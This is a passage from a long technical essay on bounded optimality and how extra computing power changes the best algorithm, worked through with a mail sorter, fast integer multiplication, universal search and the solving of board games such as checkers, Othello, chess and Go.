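Here kM is machine M with k times the speed or memory, and V* is the lowest value a program gets in any environment of complexity n. On hard enough problems, the program does as well as any rival if its machine is better by a fixed factor. The definition uses a faster machine rather than more time because the next letter will arrive on schedule either way. For ordinary computing problems, where an answer is either right or wrong and sooner is better, Russell and Subramanian proved that the algorithms meeting this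 standard are exactly those that computer scientists already call optimal.

The looser standard makes it possible for one program to suit every deadline. The construction comes from work on *anytime algorithms*, which can be interrupted at any moment and give better answers the longer they run. A *contract algorithm* is less convenient. It must receive its time allowance at the start, and if it is stopped early its output may be meaningless. In 1991 Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein showed how to turn a contract algorithm into an anytime algorithm, by running it again and again with doubled allowances. (Universal search extends the idea to all possible programs.)

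With allowances of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, the runs finish after 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run ends. Just before 15 seconds, the longest finished run is the 4-second one, which is slightly more than a quarter of the elapsed time. The same holds for every later run, so on a machine four times as fast, the doubling program always has an answer at least as good as the one it would have produced on the original machine if the deadline had been set in advance.

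Multiplying the allowance by some other number b gives a worst-case factor of b²/(b − 1). This is 4.5 for both b = 1.5 and b = 3, and reaches its minimum of 4 at b = 2. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), only doubling schedules achieve 4, under very mild assumptions.

For the sorter's original three procedures, Russell and Subramanian's universal program runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds in turn. This means it runs nothing for the first deadline, then the 2-second procedure twice, then the 7-second procedure. On the fast machine, it has an answer of quality 0.2 after 0.5 seconds and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. If the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere in 10 seconds, it scores 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine.

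That comparison makes the universal program look better than it is, because most of the gain comes from the faster machine. A program tailored to the fast machine would score 0.58, so the universal program loses about 4% there by not knowing the deadline. The loss is much larger at normal speed, where the universal program never reaches the 7-second procedure's answer in time and scores only 0.16 against 0.25.

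If there is no deadline but an answer loses value the longer it takes, the universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. Russell and Subramanian give it an aspiration level, as in Simon's satisficing, and it stops at the first answer that is good enough.

*Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) describes the factor of 4 as a trade-off between processor speed and resilience to interruption. Information about the deadline can reduce this factor. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) considers schedules whose factor never exceeds 4, even if the information is wrong. With a correct prediction of the deadline, the program can time a run to finish exactly then, which lowers the factor to 2, the same improvement as doubling the machine's speed. With only the probability distribution of the deadline, the average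 factor is at most 4 ln 2, about 2.77.

But with a single prediction, if the deadline comes even a moment early, the last run is wasted and the factor returns to nearly 4. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that, for the distribution that is hardest to schedule for, performance instead declines gradually as the error grows. *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings* (2025) extends the method to predictions that improve while the program is running, and gives an efficient way to revise the schedule after each update.

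### Is there a stable middle range?

Russell and Subramanian doubted that designs for unlimited computation are good starting points for real machines. If they are right that asymptotically bounded-optimal designs are stable on machines neither too small nor too powerful, a designer could choose a system's structure once and then calculate only how to divide time among its parts. Zilberstein and Russell showed in 1993 that this calculation takes time proportional to the number of parts when the parts are arranged in a tree with limited branching.

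In a small test using the three-procedure sorter and a 6-second deadline, the exact best program changes at 1/3, 5/6 and 7/6 of normal speed, and at no higher speed. At 7/6, the sorter already gets the highest score any of its procedures can give. The range in which the machine is "too powerful" therefore begins where the range in which it is "too small" ends, with no stable range between them.

Ignoring constant factors reverses this result. The 7-second procedure gives the best answer, and on a machine 3.5 times as fast it finishes in 2 seconds, as soon as any procedure finishes on the original machine. So a program that always runs it is asymptotically bounded-optimal for any deadline, known or uncertain. This design never has to change, but only because the constant factor being ignored is large enough to cover the whole range over which the best program changes.

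The 40 networks are a slightly better test. With a known deadline, the rule "run the largest network that fits" holds at every speed. As speed increases, only the size of the network changes, until the largest one fits. This is a change of quantity, as the conjecture suggests. But the networks are all of one kind and their accuracy rises smoothly with size, so the test included no different method that could overtake them. The conjecture is also partly true by definition, because "too small" means that slight changes in the machine alter the best design. A proper test would need a problem with several quite different methods and budgets that differ by far more than a factor of 40.

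Russell and Subramanian expected learning to be a harder case. If an agent's program is too small to hold everything the agent has to learn, the program may never reach a stable design and may have to keep rewriting itself as parts become obsolete.

### Objections to bounded optimality

The best program depends on which problems the designer expects. Eric Horvitz, the computer scientist who introduced bounded optimality in 1987, defines it in his summary *Bounded optimality* in terms of the distribution of challenges in the system's environment. Das (2006) objects in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems* that the choice of distribution is not obvious, and that the designer's beliefs may be completely wrong.

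The best choice for the mail sorter depends on how often letters arrive. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any point within 10 seconds, the 5-second procedure alone and the sequence that starts with the 2-second procedure both average 0.25. If letters arrive every 4 seconds, the sequence scores 0.2 and the single procedure scores 0. If they arrive every 6 seconds, the sequence still scores 0.2, but the single procedure scores 0.5.

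Das replies that designers should test programs on the problems they would face in actual use. This is a good answer for a mail sorter, since anyone can measure the gaps between letters. It is weaker for an agent that will do many kinds of work in places nobody has yet observed. Such an agent also has to share its computing power among its tasks, and Das points out that the best program overall may therefore not be the best for any one of them. The universal program removes the need to know when deadlines will fall, but it requires a faster machine, and the quality of each procedure still depends on which letters arrive.

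Das's other objection is that finding the best program is itself an intractable problem for any reasonably complex task. Bounded optimality moves the work of solving it from the agent to the designer. One reply is that the designer has to do this work only once. A sorter handling six letters a minute gets through more than three million in its first year, so the 1.3 million steps needed to arrange 40 networks come to less than one step per letter. For chess, there is no comparable shortcut for searching the 2^(2^26) candidate programs.

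A near-optimal program may also be much easier to find than an optimal one. Russell and Subramanian proved a bound for sorters that must learn their networks from examples. If each learned network is within 0.02 of the best one with the same running time, and each quality estimate is within 0.01 of the true value, the resulting program scores at most 0.04 below the optimum. Such guarantees exist only for some types of learned procedure.

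Where even this is impossible, Das recommends using the best program anyone has found so far. That is sensible engineering advice, but it makes computing budgets harder to compare. If the best known program changes after a machine gets faster, the reason may be the extra speed or a new idea.

*Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) explains how the economist Reinhard Selten extended the earlier objection to metalevel rationality. He argued that deciding how to think about an unfamiliar problem takes time, that the agent must also decide how to spend that time, and so on without end. Selten held that bounded rationality "should not be confused with optimization under cognitive constraints".

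Russell (2017) argues in *Defining Intelligence* that the regress comes from asking the wrong question. If an agent cannot calculate what it should do, there is no answer to what it should do. One can only ask which program would do best on average over the problems it will face, and on a finite machine that question always has an answer. This reply successfully defends the definition, but it helps the designer less, since the designer also has limited time and may never learn which program is best. The designer can still run two programs on the same letters and see which sorts more of them correctly.

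## Multiplying large numbers

Multiplication is a better test than mail sorting of how methods change with the budget, because mathematicians have found several very different ways to multiply and can compare them over an enormous range of sizes. Every correct method gives the same product, so a larger budget can change the method or its settings but not the action. The problem's size, n, is the number of digits in each of the two numbers. Some results count bits instead, which makes n about 3.3 times as large.

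### From schoolbook multiplication to Karatsuba

Schoolbook multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes n² small products for two n-digit numbers. Around 1960 the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do fundamentally better. Anatoly Karatsuba, a student at Kolmogorov's seminar, found such a method within about a week.

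Scientific American introduces the method with 12 × 34. Call the digits a = 1, b = 2, c = 3 and d = 4. The answer is 100ac + 10(ad + bc) + bd, which seems to need four products. But the middle term needs only the sum ad + bc, and

ad + bc = (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd.

So three products are enough to multiply 12 by 34. They are ac = 1 × 3 = 3, bd = 2 × 4 = 8 and (a + b)(c + d) = 3 × 7 = 21. The middle term is 21 − 3 − 8 = 10, and the answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408.

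This saves nothing worthwhile on two-digit numbers, but the letters can also stand for longer blocks of digits. For 1234 × 5678, the blocks are 12, 34, 56 and 78, and the three products are 12 × 56 = 672, 34 × 78 = 2,652 and 46 × 134 = 6,164. Each of these can be split in the same way. Every halving replaces one product with three that are half as long, so a number with n = 2^k digits ends up needing about 3^k one-digit products. Since k = log₂ n, that is

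3^(log₂ n) = n^(log₂ 3) ≈ n^1.585.

For 1,024 digits, Karatsuba's method needs about 59,000 small products and the schoolbook method more than a million.

Splitting the numbers requires extra addition and subtraction. If this takes c steps per digit, one round of splitting replaces n² steps with 3(n/2)² + cn, which is fewer only when n is greater than 4c. With c = 25, the crossover is at 100 digits. Henry (2025) puts the practical crossover at numbers of around 10^96, which have 97 digits, though it varies with the processor. A good program splits the numbers until the pieces are below the crossover, then multiplies the pieces by the schoolbook method. A person working by hand at one step per second would need almost three hours to multiply two 100-digit numbers by the schoolbook method, so people have little reason to use anything else.

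### Multiplying with Fourier transforms

Faster methods treat a number's digits as the coefficients of a polynomial. For example, 1234 is x³ + 2x² + 3x + 4 at x = 10. The product of two such polynomials has seven coefficients, and its values at any seven different points determine them. A program can evaluate both polynomials at seven points, multiply the two values at each point, and calculate the coefficients from the results.

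Evaluating a polynomial at n points ordinarily takes about n² steps, which would cancel the gain. The *fast Fourier transform*, or FFT, takes fewer steps by choosing points whose calculations overlap. It splits the polynomial into its even and odd powers, f(x) = E(x²) + xO(x²). Then f(−x) = E(x²) − xO(x²), so calculating E(x²) and O(x²) once gives the values of f at both x and −x. With suitable points, the same method works on E and O, and then on their halves, which brings the total to about n log n steps.

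In *What AI math is like*, Vitalik (2026) multiplies 1234 by 5678 this way, using eight points. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 337, which is large enough because no column of the multiplication can add up to more than 4 × 9 × 9 = 324. The columns come out as 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, and carrying the tens gives 7,006,652. For numbers this short, the method takes far longer than schoolbook multiplication. With about a million points, each transform takes 20 rounds of half a million small steps, or ten million in all, while schoolbook multiplication would take a trillion.

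The values at each point still have to be multiplied together, and for very long numbers those values are also long. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a method that does the whole multiplication in about n log n log log n steps. According to Communications of the ACM, a version of their method is at the core of the GNU Multiple Precision Arithmetic Library, which the standard arithmetic packages use. For numbers below a few hundred thousand digits, the library uses other methods, including Karatsuba's.

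The gap between the methods widens quickly as computing power grows. Ignoring constant factors and memory, Colossus 2 could in one second multiply numbers of about 5 × 10^10 digits by the schoolbook method, 3 × 10^13 digits by Karatsuba's, and 4 × 10^19 digits by a method that takes n log n steps.

### Methods for numbers too long to exist

Schönhage and Strassen conjectured that n log n steps would be enough to multiply two n-bit numbers. Harvey and van der Hoeven proved this in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* by turning the problem into multidimensional Fourier transforms whose length in each dimension is a power of two. They counted operations on single bits on a multitape Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on several tapes.

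Henry gives 2^(1729^12) bits as the size at which this method becomes worthwhile, and the exponent is about 7 × 10^38. Lloyd's limit for the universe's memory, 10^90 bits, is only about 2^299. The published proof applies only above Henry's threshold, so the real crossover could be lower, but it is doubtful that it could be low enough for a physical computer, because the method improves on Schönhage and Strassen's only by a factor of log log n. For a number that fills the universe's memory, log₂ n is 299 and log₂ of that is about 8. If the new method's constant factor is more than eight times as large as the old one's, the new method will not be faster on any physical computer.

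Computer scientists call such methods *galactic algorithms*. Lemire (2019) objected to calling this one faster at all, because n log n describes growth as n becomes large, not speed, and scientists need to make predictions about our universe. This is a fair criticism of headlines, but not of the theorem, which describes how the work grows as the size of the numbers increases without limit.

### Below n log n

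Most experts believed that n log n was the end of the line for multiplication. On 6 October 2026, in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company released a large set of results by an internal model, including a method that takes about

n(log n)^(1−ε)

bit operations, for a small positive number ε. The release also included a Fourier transform method with a bound of the same form. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists the two separately, and they count different things. The multiplication result is for multitape Turing machines and for circuits of logic gates. The Fourier result is for an idealised computer that does exact arithmetic on complex numbers in one step, however many digits they have.

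To multiply faster, Vitalik explains, the program arranges the values in a grid whose side lengths are different prime numbers. With 15 values, for example, value number v goes in the position given by the remainders of v after division by 3 and by 5. A Fourier transform along each side then gives the transform of the whole list. Doing the transforms along all the sides at once turns much of the work into *Walsh transforms*, which combine 2^k numbers at the corners of a k-dimensional cube, one dimension at a time. Given a huge batch of these cubes, the program can save a tiny fraction of the steps by adding and subtracting partly finished cubes. This requires many dimensions and many cubes, so the saving appears only when the numbers being multiplied are gigantic.

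In the original paper, ε was 2^−182, or about 1.6 × 10^−55. With that value, even if both methods had the same constant factor, n would have to reach 2^(2^(2^182)) before the new method took half as many steps as an n log n method. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, argued that mocking the tiny ε missed the point, because all the progress from 1971 to Harvey's own n log n method amounted to a factor of log log n, and any fixed positive power of log n eventually outgrows that. Harvey had not checked the proof in detail but thought the result plausible, and wanted a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) reports that outside contributors later completed one.

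Contributors also raised ε quickly. By 12 October, Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, listed 0.0016 for multiplication. A later entry by 1337isnot1337, *Conditional κ = 0.00300105 (+4.105e-5 over #4440)*, reached 0.003, assuming that OpenAI's framework holds. For the Fourier transform, ε began at 10^−13. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, called this amazing but "of absolutely no practical value, for now". Yao and Liu (2026), in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, raised ε to just over 0.00302, with a proof in Lean. Their construction combines 11,640 copies of a building block, and they note that this number affects the hidden constant factor.

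On 24 November OpenAI published a much larger improvement for the Fourier transform. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes the model of computation, a *linear circuit*. Each gate forms a weighted sum of two earlier values, and efficiency is measured by the number of gates. The transform needs at least a constant times n√(log n) gates, and n(log n)^(1/2+δ) gates are enough for any δ above zero. OpenAI proved both bounds in Lean. The weights can be any numbers, including ones that would take a real computer a great many bits to store, so the result does not by itself give a faster way to multiply integers.

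| Result | What counts as a step | Steps | Largest possible saving over n log n for n = 10^90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, October | operation on single bits | n(log n)^(1−ε), ε now about 0.003 | 2% |
| Fourier transform, October | exact complex arithmetic | n(log n)^(1−ε), ε now about 0.00302 | 2% |
| Fourier transform, November | weighted sum of two values | about n√(log n) | factor of 17 |

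The last column leaves out constant factors, and a 2% saving would survive only if these were almost identical to those of the ordinary methods. The November result could tolerate a larger difference, but Maier calculates that it saves at most a factor of four or five for a million samples, before constant factors. The paper gives neither an implementation nor explicit constants, and its model leaves out the time spent moving data, which takes up most of the running time of real FFT programs.

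None of these results changes the best known way to multiply numbers of any usable size. The best known method changes at around a hundred digits and at least once more by a few hundred thousand. From there up to numbers that would fill the universe's memory, it remains some ordinary FFT method, and more computing power only lets us multiply longer numbers. This is the kind of stable range that Russell and Subramanian expected, and it covers more than 80 powers of ten. But this comparison counts only operations, and on a planet-sized computer, where signals take a long time to travel, a method that moves less data might beat one that does less arithmetic.

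### One search through all programs

Instead of changing methods at each crossover, a designer might want a single program that is best for any amount of computing power. In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin described one for problems whose answers are easy to check. For example, finding the prime factors of a long number is hard, but checking proposed factors only requires multiplying them.

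Levin's *universal search* runs every possible program at once. A program that is l bits long gets a share 2^−l of the computing time, so a 3-bit program gets one eighth and a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024. (The programs come from a language in which no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the shares from adding up to more than 1.) Whenever a program outputs something, the search checks it, and the search stops at the first correct answer. If some program of length l would find an answer, and the check would confirm it, in t steps altogether, universal search needs about

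2^l × t

steps. In practice it would work in rounds, giving each program of up to k bits 2^(k−l) steps in round k. As with the mail sorter's doubling schedule, this costs at most another factor of 4.

The factor 2^l depends on the rival program but not on the number to be factored. Up to a constant factor, then, universal search is as fast as the best factoring program that anyone will ever write, and it needs no knowledge of how that program works. This is optimality in the same loose sense as asymptotic bounded optimality, with a constant that nobody could ignore. Suppose the best program is 1,000 bits long, which is 125 characters of text. Then the constant is

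2^1000 ≈ 10^301.

If the rival program takes a billion steps, universal search could reach it in a year on Colossus 2 only if the program were no longer than about 66 bits, or eight characters. With the 10^120 operations available to the whole universe so far, the limit would be 46 characters.

With realistic computing power, universal search therefore amounts to trying very short programs, most of which do nothing useful. Levin's theorem shows that, for problems whose answers can be checked, a single program can have a running time that grows as slowly as that of any other program, but it doesn't help in choosing a program for an actual computer. Universal search also suits multiplication poorly, because the obvious way to check a product is to multiply again.

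### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Marcus Hutter removed the need for an easy check in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002). Hutter's method starts from any program that is known to be correct, however slow, such as schoolbook multiplication. It then does three things side by side:

- It spends 10% of its time going through all possible proofs, looking for any that show another program always gives the same output within a stated time limit.
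- It spends another 10% calculating those time limits for the input in hand.
- It spends the remaining 80% running whichever program has the lowest limit so far, starting again with a doubled allowance each time.

Doubling costs a factor of 4, and having only 80% of the time raises this to 4/0.8 = 5. For any program p with such a proof, the total time on input x is at most

5 t(x) + d × (time to calculate t(x)) + c,

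where t(x) is the proved time limit for p. The numbers d and c depend on p and its proof, but not on x.

This bound is much better than Levin's because the enormous factor no longer multiplies the program's running time. Hutter's method instead adds most of it once, in the constant c, as the time needed to find the proof. But c grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of the proof's length in bits. Finding a 1,000-bit proof again takes about 10^301 steps, and a complete formal proof about a fast multiplication program could easily fill a megabyte, which would make c about 2^(8,000,000).

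Because the new multiplication method from 2026 has a computer-checked proof, Hutter's method, started from the schoolbook program, also multiplies large enough numbers in fewer than n log n steps. Programmers could have written Hutter's method as a program in 2002, and it would have had that growth rate 24 years before anyone knew the rate was possible, but they would have learned nothing from running it. Designs for time-limited universal agents use the same kind of search through programs and proofs.

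Hutter's guarantee applies only in comparison with programs that have been proved correct and fast. A program that is fast, but not provably so, can be faster than Hutter's algorithm by any margin.

### Problems with no fastest program

Some problems have no fastest program, even if constant factors are ignored. Manuel Blum proved this in 1967. In one version of his *speedup theorem*, there is a computable function, with only 0 and 1 as outputs, such that for every program that computes it, there is an exponentially faster one. If the faster program takes m steps, the slower one takes at least 2^m, on all but a finite number of inputs. The same is true of the faster program, so no program is the fastest.

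Blum built the function for this purpose. Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. To find the function's value at input x, simulate each of the first x programs for a limited time, pick one that finishes within its limit and has not been picked before, and make the value the opposite of its output. That program is then wrong at x, so it does not compute the function. Low-numbered programs have by far the longest time limits, so simulating them takes most of the time. But each program has to be ruled out only once. A program that stores a table of what happened to programs 1 to 50 can skip simulating them, and on large enough inputs it runs far faster than one without the table. A table that also covers program 51 allows an even faster program.

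Here more precomputation always helps. But nobody can be sure when a table is complete, because a program not yet ruled out may be ruled out at a later input. In 1971 Blum proved that no general procedure can turn a program for such a function into a much faster one.

This does not contradict Levin's or Hutter's results. Levin's theorem does not apply to Blum's function because there is no easy way to check whether an output of 0 or 1 is correct. Hutter's method does apply, but by Blum's theorem some other program is exponentially faster. That program must have no proof that it is correct and runs within a tight, easily calculated time limit. If it had one, Hutter's method would eventually find the proof and run within a factor of about 5 of the program's time.

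A particular computer still has a best program under Blum's theorem, because a fixed memory holds only finitely many programs. The theorem applies when inputs grow without limit, and it shows that for some problems better methods keep replacing earlier ones without end. Nobody has found an everyday problem with this property. The Fourier transform currently has a much milder version of it, since the November result provides a method for δ = 0.1, a better one for δ = 0.01, and so on, with no best one in the series. Each reduction in δ saves only a small power of log n, and a single method that reaches n√(log n) exactly may yet be found.

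## Playing checkers, chess and Go

In a board game, unlike in multiplication, more computing power can change which move a program chooses as well as how it chooses, because a program that cannot calculate to the end of the game has to estimate which positions are good.

### Working backward from the end

Suppose two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. A player facing one or two matches wins by taking them all. A player facing three loses, because either move leaves the opponent one or two. With four matches, the right move is therefore to take one and leave three. This procedure, called *minimax*, follows every line of play to the end and then works backward, assuming that each player always picks their own best move.

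A pile of 100 matches allows about 6 × 10^20 different games. Searching them all takes a huge number of operations but almost no memory. Because many games pass through the same pile sizes, a program can instead fill in a table of 100 results, starting with the smallest pile, though this takes memory for every position. It can also use a formula: the player to move loses against perfect play exactly when the pile size is a multiple of three. The formula takes almost no computation or memory, but someone has to discover it.

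Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games but, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), only 5,478 legal positions, or 765 if rotations and reflections count as the same. The gap is much wider in larger games. Othello has around 10^28 positions, while *An estimation method for game complexity* (2019) puts the size of its game tree at about 6 × 10^54.

### Shannon's two chess programs

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, pointed out that under perfect play every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, and that minimax could in principle determine which. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about a thousand possibilities, and a 40-move game gives 10^120 lines of play. At a million lines per second, choosing the first move would take more than 10^90 years. Shannon also considered a "dictionary" listing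 the right move for every position, but rejected it because it would need about 10^43 entries.

Shannon's practical program stops the search early and estimates the value of the positions it has reached. His example formula gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each badly placed pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. If White has a rook against Black's knight, one more weak pawn than Black and five more available moves, the estimate is 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 points in White's favour.

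Minimax then treats these estimates as final results. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White chooses the first of the three moves.

Shannon expected this program to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side would mean evaluating about 10^9 positions, which would take over 16 minutes at a million per second. Its estimates would also be misleading in the middle of an exchange. If the players were trading queens, for example, White would appear to be a queen ahead until Black recaptured. A better program would follow exchanges until they finished and examine only promising moves. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had recorded one chess master choosing a move after considering 44 positions.

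Shannon argued that a chess program's strategy should be "matched to the capacities and weakness of the computer" rather than copied from chess masters. The program should calculate far more than a person does, but still be somewhat selective about which moves it examines.

### Getting more strength from each operation

*Alpha-beta pruning* skips moves that cannot affect the result. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves, and Black has three replies to each. The program first finds that one move guarantees White +1. If the first reply it examines to the second move leaves White with −7, it can skip the other two replies, because White will not play that move. If the same happens with the third move, the program evaluates five positions instead of nine.

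With b moves in each position and a search d moves deep, counting both players' moves, full minimax examines about b^d positions. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) explains that alpha-beta needs only about b^(d/2) if it always tries the best moves first. The billion evaluations that took Shannon's program six moves deep could then take it twelve moves deep. At any fixed depth, alpha-beta gives the same value as full minimax, so the program chooses a different move only because it can search deeper in the same time.

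Modern selective search uses a neural network to decide where to look. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself. For each position, its network gives every legal move a probability and estimates the result of the game. Programs of this type repeatedly extend the move with the highest value of

Q + c P √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average result the search has found for a move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and P is the probability the network gives that move. N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c sets how much the search explores. With c = 1.5 and N = 100, a favoured move with Q = 0.2, P = 0.5 and 80 tries scores 0.29. A neglected move with Q = 0.1, P = 0.2 and 9 tries scores 0.40, so the search tries the neglected move next.

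Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained such a program on eight graphics processors for two and a half days. On the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%. The network reached 1,658 points without search, 2,456 with 100 searches per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000, and 3,251 with 100,000. The gains shrank as the number of searches grew, from almost 800 points for the first 100 to 137 for the last 90,000.

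An *endgame table* replaces search with stored results. A program lists every position with few pieces and works backward from those where the game is over. The number of pieces never increases during a game, so the results for three pieces can use those for two, and so on.

### Solving checkers and Othello

A game can be solved to different degrees. In Hex, two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, and the first player can always win. An extra piece never hurts, so if the second player had a winning strategy, the first could make any move and then use that strategy. But on large boards nobody knows how the first player should play. A *weak solution* includes a strategy that achieves the best result a player can force from the starting position, and a *strong solution* covers every position.

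Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers in 2007, after 18 years of work, and showed that the game is a draw with perfect play. Their endgame tables for up to eight pieces took seven years to calculate, but faster computers repeated the work in a month in 2001. The final tables covered all 39 trillion positions with up to ten pieces and took up 237 gigabytes. A search from the starting position then examined roughly 10^14 more positions, until every line of play needed for the proof reached the tables or ended sooner.

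A table of every checkers position would have needed 5 × 10^20 entries, and alpha-beta search alone would have examined about 10^21 positions, even under assumptions that Schaeffer and colleagues called unreasonably optimistic. Combining a table with search took millions of times less work than either alone. They also saved memory by storing only the first part of the proof, about 10^7 positions, and recalculating the rest on request in about two minutes.

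Othello has about 10^28 positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved that it is also a draw. He first made rough estimates for all 2,958,551 distinct positions with 50 empty squares, and chose 2,587 of them that would settle the game if the estimates were right. To prove those estimates, he solved 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, which required searching 1.5 × 10^18 positions. At the speed he reports, this would take one 3-gigahertz processor core about 1,300 years, but a supercomputer could solve many of the 1.5 billion positions in parallel.

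Much of the work of solving checkers went into positions where one side was clearly ahead. A strong player can ignore an obviously bad move, but a proof has to show that it fails. Solving a game can therefore take far more computation than playing it almost perfectly. Marion Tinsley, the world checkers champion, came close to perfect play, losing only three games between 1950 and 1991.

### Which computers could solve chess?

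John Tromp checked a random sample of two million positions to produce the estimate in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 × 10^44*. For Go, Tromp and Farnebäck (2016) calculated the exact number of legal positions in *Combinatorics of Go*. According to *Sequencing Chess* (2016), that number is about 2.1 × 10^170, or 1% of all the ways to mark each of the board's 361 points as black, white or empty.

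The table below assumes 1,000 operations per position and the compression of the checkers tables, about 154 positions per byte.

| Game | Positions | Time for Colossus 2 to examine each one once | Size of a complete table | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | 3 minutes | 3 × 10^18 bytes | 2007, draw |
| Othello | 10^28 | 110 years | 6 × 10^25 bytes | 2023, draw |
| Chess | 4.8 × 10^44 | 5 × 10^18 years | 3 × 10^42 bytes | no |
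| Go | 2.1 × 10^170 | 2 × 10^144 years | 10^168 bytes | no |

How much computing power chess would need depends heavily on the method.

| Way to solve chess | Positions or lines | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every line | 10^120 | very little | more operations than the whole universe can have performed |
| Alpha-beta at its best, storing nothing | 10^60 | very little | star-powered computer: 3 × 10^13 years |
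| Complete table | 5 × 10^44 | 3 × 10^43 bits | Earth-sized computer: 7 million years; star-powered computer: about 6 days |
| Search plus endgame tables | 10^29 to 3 × 10^30, if chess resembles checkers and Othello | unknown | Colossus 2: 1,000 to 30,000 years; Earth-sized computer: under 2 seconds |

Memory alone does not rule out a complete table. At one bit per atom, the density in Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter, the table would weigh about 2.5 × 10^18 kilograms, half as much as the Earth's atmosphere. A table that followed the fifty-move rule exactly would have to be larger. Signal delay is a bigger problem for a star-powered computer. The program has to work backward one move at a time, and the longest win in the existing seven-piece chess tables takes 549 moves, or over a thousand counting both sides. If each round had to wait 17 minutes for a signal to cross a shell as wide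 as the Earth's orbit, the delays over that many rounds would add almost two weeks.

The last row is much less certain. If N is the number of positions in a game, solving checkers took a search of about N^0.68 positions and solving Othello took about N^0.65, and the estimates for chess use the same exponents. Two games are weak evidence for such a rule. The checkers tables covered positions with up to 10 of the game's 24 pieces, while the chess tables cover up to 7 of 32, so a search would have to go much further to reach them. Takizawa suggested that chess might be the next major game to be solved, but that it might need theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) covers a version of chess on a 5-by-5 board, with about 9 × 10^18 positions.

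A complete table for Go would need far more than the 10^90 bits that the universe can store. Search without a table is also infeasible, because about 250 possible moves in each position and 150 moves in a game give 10^360 lines of play, which alpha-beta reduces only to 10^180. Even a method that needed only the square root of the number of positions, a far greater reduction than the checkers or Othello solutions achieved, would need 10^85 positions. If each of the roughly 10^24 stars in the observable universe powered a computer for ten billion years, the computers would perform about 3 × 10^83 operations in total. Lloyd's limit of 10^120 operations is higher, but it assumes that all the energy in the universe has gone into computing since the Big Bang.

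These figures apply only to search and tables, so they don't rule out a formula like the one for the matches. Shannon thought there would probably never be one for chess, because its rules are so arbitrary. Mathematicians have proved that the time needed for perfect play in chess, and in Go under some rules, grows exponentially with the size of the board, so no quick formula works for every size. But these proofs don't apply to a board of one fixed size.

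Colossus 2 therefore already has enough computing power that adding more could not improve its result against a perfect opponent at checkers or Othello. It is at least a thousand times too slow to solve chess within a year, and no computer that anyone could build would come close to solving Go.

### Perfect moves that nobody can explain

Endgame tables have overturned some expert opinions. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson built a table for king and queen against king and rook, which players considered a routine win. The American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could beat the table's defence within 50 moves, and failed. He studied the endgame, tried again and captured the rook on the fiftieth move. Thompson later showed that two bishops usually beat a knight, in up to 66 moves, although experts had long believed that the side with the knight could draw.

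Longer wins are harder still to understand. One checkers position with ten pieces takes 279 moves to win, counting both players' moves. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé looked at six-piece chess endings that take more than 200 moves and concluded that a grandmaster would be no better at them than someone who had learned chess the day before. The tables contain the right result for every position, but people have not found principles that would let them play these endings without a table, though short ones may exist. If they don't, a player with little memory cannot play these endings perfectly, no matter how well they are taught.

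### Paying during training or during play

Training a neural network is also work done in advance. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search this training can replace. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, the largest on which another program could play perfectly. For each tenfold increase in training computation, a program needed only about one-fifteenth as much computation during play to be equally strong. This held until the program examined only one position per move.

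The best split of computation between training and play therefore depends on how many moves the program will make. Suppose one program takes 10^16 operations to train and 1.5 × 10^10 for each move. Another of equal strength takes 10^17 to train and 10^9 for each move. The second needs 9 × 10^16 more operations for training but 1.4 × 10^10 fewer per move, so it uses less computation in total after about 6.4 million moves.

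Jones also found that a program with twice as much training computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of their games. The odds are the same in a lottery where each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found that strength grew similarly with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago.

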